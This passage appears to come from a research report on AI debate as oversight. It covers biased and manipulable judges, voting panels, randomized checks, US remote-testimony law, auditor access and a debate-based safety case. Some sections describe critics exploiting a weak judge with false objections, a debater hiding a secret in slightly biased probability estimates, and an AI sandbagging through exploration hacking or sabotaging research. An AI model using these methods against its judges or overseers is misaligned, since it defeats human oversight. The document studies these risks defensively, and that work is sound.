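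In another 2026 experiment, Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI judge, but the result was less favourable. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with false objections, and judge hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues started with a model that had nearly mastered its problems, then restricted how much it could reason. That might explain the different results, but nobody has compared the two set-ups directly.

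Even an honest critic may have trouble convincing a judge. The critic improved only slowly when Kenton and colleagues rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. When they had it classify solutions itself, it learned to do so accurately, so the difficulty was in convincing the judge that a solution was wrong.

### A judge who expects the AI to be right

Sometimes a judge leans towards one answer before reading any argument. Most debate experiments avoid this by assigning the answers at random, so the judge has no reason to expect either side to be right. But someone supervising an AI system will often know which answer the system gave and that the system is usually correct.

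In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied judges in this position by asking 192 people two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could question an older OpenAI chatbot, which they knew was usually but not always right. Half first read an AI-written argument for each answer.

| Who answered | Right |
|---|---|
| People alone | 55% |
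| People with the chatbot | 69% |
| People with the chatbot, after reading both arguments | 73% |
| The chatbot alone | 75% |

People would have done at least as well by accepting the chatbot's answer every time. Reading both arguments didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall, but it made them less inclined to follow the chatbot, and they were more accurate on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Those questions matter most to an overseer, but this comparison was not planned in advance, so it needs repeating.

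The researchers also looked at 72 conversations in which the chatbot started with the wrong answer but the person ended up with the right one. In 40 of them, the person drew contradictory statements out of the chatbot or pieced the right answer together from its replies to different questions. Persistent questioning can therefore overcome the urge to defer, at least with a chatbot as inconsistent as this one.

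Giving judges more than short text statements does not easily solve the problem. In a second study, people who searched the web to check long answers from GPT-4 became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong. People who expect an answer to be right may look for supporting evidence and stop when they find some.

Hiding the AI's own answer from the judge would be a more direct remedy. If two debaters argue for different answers and the judge doesn't know which one the AI originally gave, the judge can't simply defer to the AI. The overseer can still see the original answer.

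Short text-only statements wouldn't remove the judge's own opinions. Irving and colleagues describe a debate in which Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. Bob's best reply may depend on facts that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Bob then has to persuade the judge of those facts too, and a tight word limit gives him less room to do it.

### Would more judges help?

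Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, or giving more weight to people who prove better at judging. Voting helps if the judges are right more than half the time and make different mistakes. If three independent judges are each right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*), which is 64.8% when each judge is right 60% of the time but only 35.2% when each is right 40% of the time.

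Manipulation can therefore make a panel less accurate than a single judge. Suppose that each judge would be right 55% of the time, and that rhetoric on the wrong side lowers this by 8.6 points to 46.4%. A panel of three would then be right 44.6% of the time instead of 57.5%. A panel of 101 would be right less than a quarter of the time, because adding judges who share this weakness makes a wrong verdict more likely.

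Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same kind of debate and counted their answers as votes. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before reading the debate and 62.5% after. Weighting the votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and 65.3% was the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people.

Most of the rise of almost 20 points came from the debates rather than from voting. Voting also made the rise look larger, because it lowered the starting accuracy as well as raising the final accuracy. Individuals in the same pool were right about 61% of the time after a debate, so equal votes added about one point and weighted votes about four. The percentages are consistent with 72 groups, and if so, weighting the votes changed the result for only two of them. The researchers also formed these groups from data they had already collected, rather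 than running a separate experiment.

Weighting votes by confidence might work, since people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time. But fallacies and jargon may also raise a judge's confidence, and nobody has tested weighted votes on debates that contain them.

Discussion helped accuracy less than voting did. When groups of people talked for three to ten minutes after a debate, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. For panels of AI judges, the effect of discussion depended on which judges were on the panel.

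| AI panel | Accuracy after the debate | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model, required to agree | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven copies of one model | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven varied judges | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Judges that were copies of one model tended to give in to the majority. On panels of three copies, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. On varied panels of three, the figures were 18.7% and 25.8%. The varied panels combined up to five different models and also gave the judges different personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference in any of the set-ups.

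The simplest precaution for an overseer is to have different models judge separately, without requiring them to agree. *Jagged Judges* found that the level of initial agreement among a group of models was the best easy-to-measure predictor of which verdicts would change under pressure. An overseer could therefore send split decisions to a person, or ask for more evidence before accepting either answer.

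### Accepting only what passes a check

Judges on a panel still form overall impressions, which a clever debater can influence. Zhang and colleagues propose a rule that keeps such impressions out of the decision when a person reviews a single AI's answer. The reviewer accepts a claim only after enough checks have passed, and rejects it as soon as one fails. The AI can explain itself at any length, but its explanations don't count as evidence.

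Their rule depends on knowing how likely a false claim is to pass each check. Suppose an AI claims that one large matrix (a table of numbers) is the product of two others. Multiplying them by hand would be slow and error-prone. A shortcut is to multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and see whether the results match. If the claimed product is wrong, each check has at least a 50% chance of exposing it, whatever error the AI chose.

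The reviewer can also make mistakes. In the example that Zhang and colleagues work through, the reviewer carries out each check correctly about 99.1% of the time. Even if every botched check lets a false claim through, the chance of passing one check is at most

1 − 0.991 × 0.5 ≈ 0.504.

The chance of passing five in a row is at most 0.504⁵, or about 3.3%. A true claim must also pass all five. If the AI gives an adequate response 99% of the time, a true claim's chance of doing so is at least (0.99 × 0.991)⁵, or about 90.9%.

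More checks catch more false claims, but they also reject more true ones. The table extends the example, assuming the reviewer stays equally reliable throughout.

| Checks required | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Lowest chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4% | 98.2% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 94.6% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 83.0% |

In this example, if the reviewer spent the same total effort multiplying the matrices directly, the chance of a mistake would be about 6.2%. That misses the target of accepting at most 5% of false claims, which the five small checks meet. The comparison depends on how difficult each task is assumed to be. When Zhang and colleagues halve the assumed difficulty of multiplying directly, that method also meets the target.

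Random checks don't always work this well. If a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks just one, checking a requirement at random finds the problem 1% of the time. A reviewer would need 299 such checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, so going through all 100 requirements is less work. The matrix check is efficient because even one wrong number has a good chance of showing up in the result.

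The reviewer can ask about sessions that look suspicious, as long as a fixed share of the checks are chosen at random. The guarantee depends only on those random checks, so an AI can't weaken it by steering the conversation towards harmless details.

This approach is closer to a real defence against manipulation than a word limit is, because the error bound holds whatever the AI says. But it requires the reviewer to check just as reliably when the AI is trying to confuse them. A misleading reply could make someone misread a number, which would make the guarantee weaker than calculated. Zhang and colleagues haven't measured how reliably people do these checks. In their simulations with AI reviewers, answers that passed without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

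Many important claims also lack a suitable check. For example, a judge can't decide whether a medical treatment is worth its side effects by drawing requirements from a list, but can still check some of the facts behind the answer.

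## When do courts let a witness testify remotely?

Courts often have to decide between claims they can't check directly, so the law controls how witnesses give evidence. In a US criminal trial, a prosecutor who wants a witness to testify without facing the accused must show why that particular witness needs to. Civil courts apply a looser standard but still expect witnesses to come to the courtroom unless there is a good reason not to.

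### What confrontation is for

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives the accused in a criminal case the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". This right was mainly meant to prevent trial by affidavit, in which the prosecution reads out a written statement and the accused can't question the person who made it. In *Maryland v. Craig* (1990), the leading case on remote witnesses, the U.S. Supreme Court divided confrontation into four parts.

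| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Oath | Makes the witness take the matter seriously and exposes a liar to punishment for perjury |
| Cross-examination | Lets the defence test the witness's memory and bring out confusion or evasion |
| Demeanour | Lets the jury watch the witness and decide whether to believe them |
| Physical presence | Makes the witness speak in front of the accused, because it is harder to lie about people to their faces |

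Presence is supposed to change what the witness says, whereas demeanour is supposed to help the jury interpret it. A child coached by an adult to make a false accusation may not be able to repeat it with the accused sitting a few metres away. The Court also considered presence symbolically important, because people tend to feel that a trial is unfair if the accuser never has to face the accused.

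### The kindergarten case

In 1986, a grand jury in Maryland charged Sandra Ann Craig, who ran a kindergarten, with sexually abusing a six-year-old girl who had attended it. State law let a child in such a case testify by one-way closed-circuit television if testifying in the courtroom would cause such serious distress that the child could not reasonably communicate. An expert said that one of the children in the case would probably stop talking and curl up.

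The girl and three other children testified in a separate room, where the prosecutor and Craig's lawyer questioned them. Craig, the judge and the jury stayed in the courtroom and watched on a monitor. The children couldn't see Craig. She could speak to her lawyer electronically throughout, and the judge could rule on objections as usual. The jury convicted her. Maryland's highest court ordered a new trial, but the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to set that decision aside and send the case back.

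The majority held that the Constitution prefers face-to-face confrontation but doesn't always require it. Courts had long accepted some statements from people the accused could not face, such as a dying person's account of the crime. A court may therefore dispense with a face-to-face meeting if two conditions hold:

1. This is necessary to further an important public policy.
2. The testimony's reliability is assured in other ways.

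Protecting abused children from further trauma was an important enough policy. To decide that the television link was necessary, the trial judge had to hear evidence about the particular child and find that the defendant's presence would cause distress beyond ordinary nervousness. If the courtroom itself frightens a child, the judge can move everyone, including the defendant, to a less intimidating room.

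As for reliability, the children still testified under oath, the defence could still cross-examine them, and the jury could still watch them. The majority added that a child overwhelmed by seeing the defendant may be unable to testify effectively, in which case confrontation would leave the jury with less evidence.

The majority did not require judges to explore milder options before finding a restriction necessary, though it thought that doing so could strengthen the case for the restriction. Maryland's highest court had wanted the trial judge to consider two-way television first, which would have let the children see Craig on a screen. Eight states already allowed such systems.

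### The dissent

In a dissent joined by three other justices, Justice Antonin Scalia argued that the Constitution guarantees the accused particular procedures, including facing the witness, rather than reliable evidence itself. The framers chose those procedures because they thought they would produce reliable evidence. In his view, the majority had reduced the right to its purpose, then dropped the right because that purpose could be served without it. He compared this to holding that a jury is not an indispensable part of the right to a jury trial.

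He also disputed that remote testimony was necessary, because the prosecution can protect a child who can't communicate in front of the defendant by not calling them as a witness. He argued that the state really wanted more convictions of guilty people, which is a reasonable aim but has to be weighed against the risk of convicting innocent ones. This is a strong objection to how the majority described the state's interest, but it is less convincing as a practical answer, because an abused child may be the only witness.

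Scalia also worried about how far the reasoning would extend. Confrontation is meant to put pressure on witnesses, so he thought a witness's inability to bear the pressure couldn't excuse removing it. Otherwise, a witness who was unable to risk perjury could testify without an oath, and one unable to face hostile questions could avoid cross-examination. The majority's answer depends on keeping all the other protections, so the case gives little support to anyone who wants to remove several at once.

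### One witness at a time

Two years before *Craig*, in *Coy v. Iowa*, the Court had ruled against a screen that hid the defendant from two child witnesses. Iowa had relied on a general presumption that such children would suffer trauma, without any finding about these two. Mississippi later went further and gave every child witness a right to a screen.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this approach in *Pitts v. Mississippi* (2025). Jeffrey Pitts was tried for sexually abusing his daughter, who was four by then. The prosecution mentioned that her guardian thought she would find it difficult to testify facing her father, but it declined to present any evidence. The trial judge allowed a screen because state law appeared to require it. According to SCOTUSblog's *Pitts v. Mississippi*, all nine justices agreed that this was not enough. A judge must hear evidence and decide that the particular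 child needs the screen, however young the child is and whatever state law requires.

Mississippi's highest court had tried to distinguish the case from *Craig* because everyone had stayed in the same room. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that a screen and a television link both prevent a face-to-face meeting, so both need the same finding. The screen stopped the girl from seeing her father, but the jury could still see her clearly. The Court still found a violation, so the right protects more than the jury's view of the witness.

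The state courts could still uphold Pitts's conviction without a new trial if the prosecution showed beyond reasonable doubt that the error had not contributed to the verdict.

The Court has also restricted who can answer questions on an absent witness's behalf. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) summarises *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), in which a forensic expert told a jury about drug tests that another analyst had carried out. This violated the defendant's right to confrontation because the defence could question the expert but not the analyst whose statements the expert was relaying. Lower courts disagree about whether an expert may rely on an absent analyst's report without describing it to the jury, though most have decided that this isn't allowed either.

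### Civil trials

The Sixth Amendment covers only criminal prosecutions. In federal civil trials, Rule 43(a) requires witnesses to testify in open court, but a judge can allow remote testimony "for good cause in compelling circumstances and with appropriate safeguards" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Judicial Proposal to Ease Remote Testimony Limits Draws Concerns*, 2026). Like the test in *Craig*, this standard requires a reason for remote testimony and some protection for the quality of the evidence. But it applies to any witness, the reason need not be an important public policy, and the judiciary can change the standard through its ordinary rule-making.

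Courts relied heavily on video during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in April 2024 the committee on civil rules set up a group to study remote testimony, according to JD Supra's *Is the Future of the Civil Trial Hybrid?*. In January 2026, the committee that oversees all the federal rules discussed loosening Rule 43(a), which governs remote testimony in civil trials. One chief judge feared being "besieged" with requests.

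Bloomberg Law's *Remote Testimony Change Would Raise Risk of Abuse, Gamesmanship* defends in-person testimony because it lets the jury assess a witness's credibility directly. The lie-detection experiments offer little support for this argument, since people judge honesty about as well without seeing the speaker. The immigration cases suggest that a video hearing may change what people do as well as how they look, which is a better reason for caution.

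A separate proposal concerns witnesses who don't want to testify. According to ArentFox Schiff's *No Courthouse, No Problem*, some judges hold that they can't compel a witness who is not a party to the case to testify from more than 100 miles away, and they measure that distance from the courthouse even for remote testimony. The proposed amendment to Rule 45 would measure it from the place where the witness has to appear, which could be an office near the witness.

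The civil rules committee advanced this proposal in April 2026 (Overley, 2026, *Judiciary Panel Backs Legal Finance Project, Subpoena Rules*). If approved, it would likely take effect in December 2027, according to Esquire Solutions' *Proposed Rule 45 Amendments Clarify Subpoena Power Over Distant Witnesses*. Any change to Rule 43(a) is further behind, so its strict wording still applies. In *LCJ Public Comment on Proposed Amendment to FRCP 45*, Lawyers for Civil Justice asks that a judge first decide whether remote testimony is appropriate in the case. Without that step, a rule about where a witness must sit could gradually make remote testimony routine.

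### When the witness is a machine

All these rules are written for a witness who can swear an oath and answer questions. Courts now also receive AI output, such as a program's output that two faces match. Furman, a federal judge who chairs the committee on evidence rules, explains that the rule against hearsay (statements made out of court) probably doesn't cover such output. Courts usually deal with hearsay by bringing in the speaker for cross-examination, but nobody can cross-examine a program.

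A human expert who uses AI to reach an opinion must satisfy Rule 702, which requires that the opinion help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. But a party can instead call the technician who ran the program and doesn't know how it works. The party then usually only has to show that the output is relevant and authentic, according to the National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), and the court never properly examines the program's reliability.

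Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the four requirements for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The evidence committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department voting against. The proposal received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026).

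Supporters include the American College of Trial Lawyers, which argues that AI output often works like expert testimony and should meet the same standard. Some opponents saw no problem yet to solve, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

The most common complaint was about the word "machine". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that a computer printout is machine-generated too. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice feared the rule would cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. The article also describes a worry that only one side may be able to afford the experts needed to explain a complex system. The rule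 also wouldn't help with deepfakes, because it covers only evidence that a party acknowledges is AI-generated.

In May 2026, the committee rewrote the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of machines. The new version ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, and it requires the party to warn the other side in advance. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof of reliability, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate. The draft's explanatory note tells judges to consider, among other things:

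- whether tests of the system resembled the case at hand
- whether its training data represented the people involved
- what records it keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce the output
- whether independent evaluators and the other side had access to it.

The note also acknowledges that the inability to cross-examine AI remains a concern even after a judge admits the evidence. It suggests warning jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

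The rewrite did not settle the rule's scope. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that invited experts at a meeting on 15 October 2026 still struggled to separate AI output from ordinary uses of software. By early November, officials were moving towards shelving the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already said in May that the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

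Ontario, in Canada, may act sooner. According to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), its Civil Rules Committee has sent the province's Attorney General rules that would make parties disclose which AI system they used, how its developers trained it and what prompts it received. Judges would still decide whether the evidence is reliable. Disclosing the prompt is particularly useful with a language model, because a court would read a report very differently if it knew someone had asked the model for the strongest case against the defendant.

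### From the courtroom to AI debate

*Craig*'s most useful idea for designers of AI debate is that a restriction should match the cause of the problem. When critics in Google DeepMind's training experiment won by writing at length, a word limit dealt with the cause, which a ban on questions would not have done. Although *Pitts* requires proof of need for every child, designers don't have to prove the need for a restriction in every debate, because a debater has no individual right at stake. Tests on a representative set of debates are enough if they use the same kind of question and the same judge.

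In *Craig*, the Court also kept cross-examination when it gave up face-to-face testimony, and designers who remove one protection from a debate have a similar reason to keep questioning. As in court, they should protect the opponent's questions first, because the opponent knows the case.

Furman's point that AI can't be cross-examined is true of a face-matching program but only partly true of a language model. An AI debater can answer questions, and so can isolated copies of it. But its account of how it reached an answer may be wrong, so questioning can't replace the testing that draft Rule 707 calls for. The oath also has no real equivalent for a model. Losing a debate in training can discourage lying, but only if the judge notices the lie.

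The rights and dignity of the accused do not carry over to AI debaters. Scalia's objection is powerful because a defendant may be entitled to face an accuser even if this does not improve accuracy. An AI debater has no such entitlement, so designers can judge a restriction on it by its effects. But if a debate were used to decide whether a person had committed fraud, that person would still have a claim to see and answer the evidence, no matter how accurate the debate was.

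## When is it justified to restrict a debater, a judge or an overseer?

A US court that keeps a witness away from the accused has to say what harm this prevents. Designers of AI debates also need reasons for their restrictions, and a reason that justifies restricting one participant may not justify restricting another. For example, a rule that makes debaters more precise could leave a judge ignorant, and a rule that protects a company's secrets could stop an overseer from finding out whether the debates work.

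### Judges

Researchers restrict judges in order to imitate a supervisor who knows less than the AI. Hiding a story from the judge is an easy way to do this, and the experimenters can still look up the right answer. This reason doesn't apply outside an experiment, because a person who supervises a real system already knows less than it does. Hiding more from them would probably make them worse at the job. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 tests, every AI judge did better with the article than with a debate about it.

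Saving the judge's attention is a more practical reason to withhold the source, but it rarely justifies a ban. A judge with ten minutes won't read a 300-page contract even if allowed to, so a ban only matters when they want to check something in it. A ban may still make sense if judges use the source badly, as perhaps happened in the 2022 debates, where they had 90 seconds to skim the story.

Restrictions can also limit manipulation, although ordinary debate allows far too many possible messages for anyone to test them all in advance. Two narrower rules look more useful. The first stops debaters from arguing with the judge after the verdict, which deprives the judge of nothing. The second hides which answer the AI originally gave. The judge loses useful evidence this way, because the AI is often right, but a judge who just defers to the AI adds nothing to its answer.

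### Debaters

Some restrictions on debaters force them to be precise. A debater who has to name an answer at the start, or say what "between 5 and 10" means, can't change the answer or the meaning later to escape an objection. An honest debater loses little by this. Length limits are less reliable. They stop debaters from winning through volume, but when the limit was 250 characters, honest debaters were ambiguous too.

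Isolating copies of a debater is easier to defend, because cross-examination doesn't work if the copies can coordinate their answers. Doubly-efficient debate also uses isolated copies to make random choices. Each debater asks a copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1, and the system adds the two numbers and drops the whole-number part, so 0.7 and 0.5 give 0.2. A copy that already knew the other number could choose its own number to produce any result.

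The remaining reason to restrict a debater is to stop it from revealing certain information. For example, a debate about one patient's treatment might draw on a medical file full of details the judge shouldn't see. Banning false statements doesn't prevent the debater from revealing those details, because they can be true.

### How a truthful debate can give away a secret

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026) shows that a debater can follow the rules, win with a correct answer and still reveal unwanted information through the transcript. Its simplest example is a search, which works the same way with code files.

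Suppose a program has 1,000 files, 500 from each of two teams. Forty files contain a fault, 30 from one team and 10 from the other. A debater has to name one faulty file, so it opens files at random until it finds one. This takes 25 tries on average, whichever team did worse, and the answer is always correct. But three times out of four, the file comes from the team with more faults. Someone who reads the answer and guesses that the file's team has more faults will be right 75% of the time. With answers from three separate searches, guessing the team named most often would be right about 84% of the time.

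The debater in this example isn't trying to reveal anything. If it were, it could do so by searching one team's files more often, while still giving only correct answers.

The paper's general model separates a debater's task, which is to win, from a hidden aim the debater may also have, which in the paper is to tell the judge about a fact outside the debate. Suppose the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove that it is while choosing evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but also forms an opinion about who is to blame, which Bob had no reason to contest.

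The main theorem applies this model to a form of cross-examination in which Alice gives a probability for each new bit of a long calculation and Bob can object to it. The system draws each bit using her probability. Honest debaters estimate these probabilities from samples, so the rules have to tolerate small errors, which lets Alice hide a signal. She adds a small amount Δ to every estimate if the secret is "yes" and subtracts Δ if it is "no".

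The tolerance depends on a number *d*, which is at least 150 and grows with the calculation's sensitivity to small errors. If Δ is below 1/(16*d*), Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the calculation's chance of ending in "yes". If *d* is 150, she could report 50.04% instead of 50% at every step without hurting her chances.

The information Alice reveals grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where Δ is the bias and *T* is the number of steps, until the transcript gives away most of the secret. If the bias is halved, she needs four times as many steps to reach the same value of Δ²*T*. At a bias of 0.04 percentage points, Δ²*T* reaches 1 after 6.25 million steps. This is only a rough guide to the scale, because the theorem leaves out a constant factor.

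A debate in ordinary English has far fewer steps, but its debaters can do much more than shift a probability slightly, since they choose which true facts to mention and in what order. The bridge example is therefore more worrying in practice than the theorem, although the theorem doesn't measure how much such choices reveal. The theorem also counts information in the transcript even if the judge doesn't notice it.

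In the paper's partial remedy, Bob can object to a steady drift as well as to a single bad estimate. The judge averages Alice's errors over a window of recent steps, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. Random errors mostly cancel out, leaving any constant bias. A window of 256 steps is long enough to catch a bias of 1/(16*d*). Alice then wins at most one time in 150 if she has this bias, compared with at least 60% of the time if she is unbiased and her claim is true.

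To get this protection, the judge must check the whole window instead of one step. The check can't help with the file search, where there is no bias to find. Alice might also evade it by raising some estimates and lowering others in a pattern that carries the secret.

The paper also mentions shorter debates, less precise numbers and limits on who can read the transcript, but doesn't analyse their effects. Limiting who can read the transcript after the verdict seems the safest restriction to try first, since it can't make the verdict less accurate, but it doesn't help if the judge is the person who mustn't learn the secret.

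### Overseers who can only ask questions

Restrictions on overseers usually come from cost, secrecy or contract, and rarely from a wish to make oversight more accurate. They affect outside auditors most, because auditors depend on the company for everything they see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) divides auditors' access into four types.

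| Type of access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to questions | Test behaviour on chosen examples |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word | Search more efficiently for inputs that cause failures |
| White-box | The model's weights and activations, and the ability to train it further | Look for hidden knowledge and abilities |
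| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Trace faults to their causes and run tests the company missed |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box auditors can find failures but can't show that there are none, because nobody can try every input. For example, an auditor with black-box access can test whether a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear only by trying examples. With white-box access, the auditor can also check the model's activations for signs of the user's politics. If the auditor finds none, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to the user's politics, though the auditor's method may have missed the signal.

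Further training can also reveal abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out. Casper and colleagues cite work in which a small number of harmful examples almost completely undid a model's safety training. Black-box tests are also weaker if the company knows the questions, because it can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for a useful audit. It points out that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. The same tests also work on any kind of model, and an auditor has less to leak. The two papers are closer than their emphasis suggests, since both leave room for stronger access.

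Black-box access would let an auditor run AI debates on questions with known answers and measure how often judges answer correctly. That would cover much of what an overseer needs to know, but it wouldn't show whether the debaters had planned in their private reasoning to mislead the judge, or whether training had taught them to stop writing such plans down.

Developers worry mainly about security. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes several risks of giving auditors access. An auditor who sees word probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and structure. One who receives a version without safeguards could use it in a cyberattack. Auditors who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising auditors also takes up staff time.

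Companies can reduce most of these risks without limiting auditors to asking questions. They can run an auditor's analysis on their own servers, so the model's weights never leave them, or let auditors develop their tests on a mock model first. They can also use secure rooms, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. They add that a company's own employees may be more likely than auditors to take secrets to a competitor, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. But they acknowledge that a company may have less control over auditors than over its staff, and that nobody has yet designed an interface that is flexible, thorough and secure.

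Charnock and colleagues suggest matching access to the stakes. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while white-box access and full information would suit a model whose release depends on the audit. Limited time is also a restriction, and they note that two outside evaluators had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to see training processes and governance records and to interview staff. They say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should hold the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. Glazer and Rubinstein's listener reasons in a similar way about the argument a debater didn't use. This rule discourages companies from refusing access to hide something, but somebody has to decide what counts as a good reason, and Brundage and colleagues propose leaving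 that to independent arbitration.

### Who decides what an auditor can publish?

In negotiations with outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what the evaluators published, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies feared leaks of trade secrets, but information they regard as a trade secret can also be relevant to how dangerous a model is.

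On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that this access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier still need the company's approval to publish.

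OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

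All of this access is voluntary. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined possible legislation that would give independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Without legislation, a company can withdraw when an audit becomes uncomfortable. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could leave at any time and remove non-public information about themselves. Some of the removed details supported METR's main claims, and the published report didn't always mention the removal.

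Keeping information secret does less damage if an independent person has seen it. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it read both the redacted and unredacted drafts. It also requested more non-public evidence and received some of it. As a result, both the report and the review were revised several times. Members of the public who couldn't see all of this material could still read the judgement of a reviewer who had seen more of it.

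### Which assumptions can a restriction break?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The AI works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The case for safety rests on four claims:

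1. Training has taught the AI to play the debate game well.
2. An AI that plays the game well gives correct answers nearly all the time.
3. The AI's error rate stays low in use, because debates keep checking its work and training continues.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

An overseer with too little access may be unable to support the claim about training. An AI could avoid certain winning arguments because it doesn't want training to reinforce them, which is called exploration hacking. Several of the methods that Buhl and colleagues suggest for detecting this require access to the model's weights or its training, so an auditor who can only ask questions couldn't try them. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking.

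Restricting the judge can undermine the claim that good play leads to correct answers. In Buhl and colleagues' safety case sketch, debate should give the same answer as a process in which people judge the end of every branch of the argument. But people who see only those end points won't notice when a debater changes the meaning of a word from one branch to another. Cross-examination deals with this problem, but prover-estimator debate, which the sketch uses, doesn't. Buhl and colleagues hope that future protocols will combine the two.

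This claim also requires human input to be reliable enough. Random mistakes, such as judges misreading one extract in 20 at random, make training noisier but should roughly cancel out over many training examples. Systematic mistakes don't cancel out, because they repeatedly reward the same wrong behaviour. For example, if judges always believe a claim that comes with a technical-sounding reason, the AI will learn to supply one.

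A restriction can introduce a systematic error. The ban on showing blank pixels probably did this in the 2018 digit experiment, where the judge kept mistaking 5s for 8s. In the safety case, a model imitates the human judges, so it would learn such errors too.

Some restrictions make human input more reliable. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block claims about which people are likely to be systematically wrong. They also suggest giving judges better tools, which serves the same purpose by expanding what judges can do.

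A small rise in errors can invalidate the claim about harm. Suppose sabotage takes 40 bad actions and the AI takes 1,000 actions in each session. At an error rate of 1%, we would expect about 10 bad actions, which is too few even if every one contributes to the sabotage. At 5%, we would expect about 50, which could be enough. A restriction that lowered accuracy from 99% to 95% might look harmless in an experiment but would remove the safety margin.

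Buhl and colleagues don't think their argument is strong with current techniques, and they expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts. That is a reason to be wary of restricting judges when nobody has measured how the restriction affects accuracy.

### Five tests for a restriction

This report draws the five tests below from the experiments, court cases and arguments described so far. No standard or published protocol sets them out together.

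1. The restriction prevents a harm that its designers can name.
2. What it removes is uninformative, or the person who needs it can get it back by asking.
3. It binds both sides equally, or there is a good reason for the difference.
4. The honest side can still prove its point.
5. Somebody has compared the results with those of an open channel.

Naming the harm that a restriction is meant to prevent keeps the restriction narrow. If the harm is a leak, "on request" may mean that a trusted third party looks at the material and answers the question, as METR did with the unredacted drafts.

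Equal limits can be unfair if one side has more to prove, such as that every part of a machine works.

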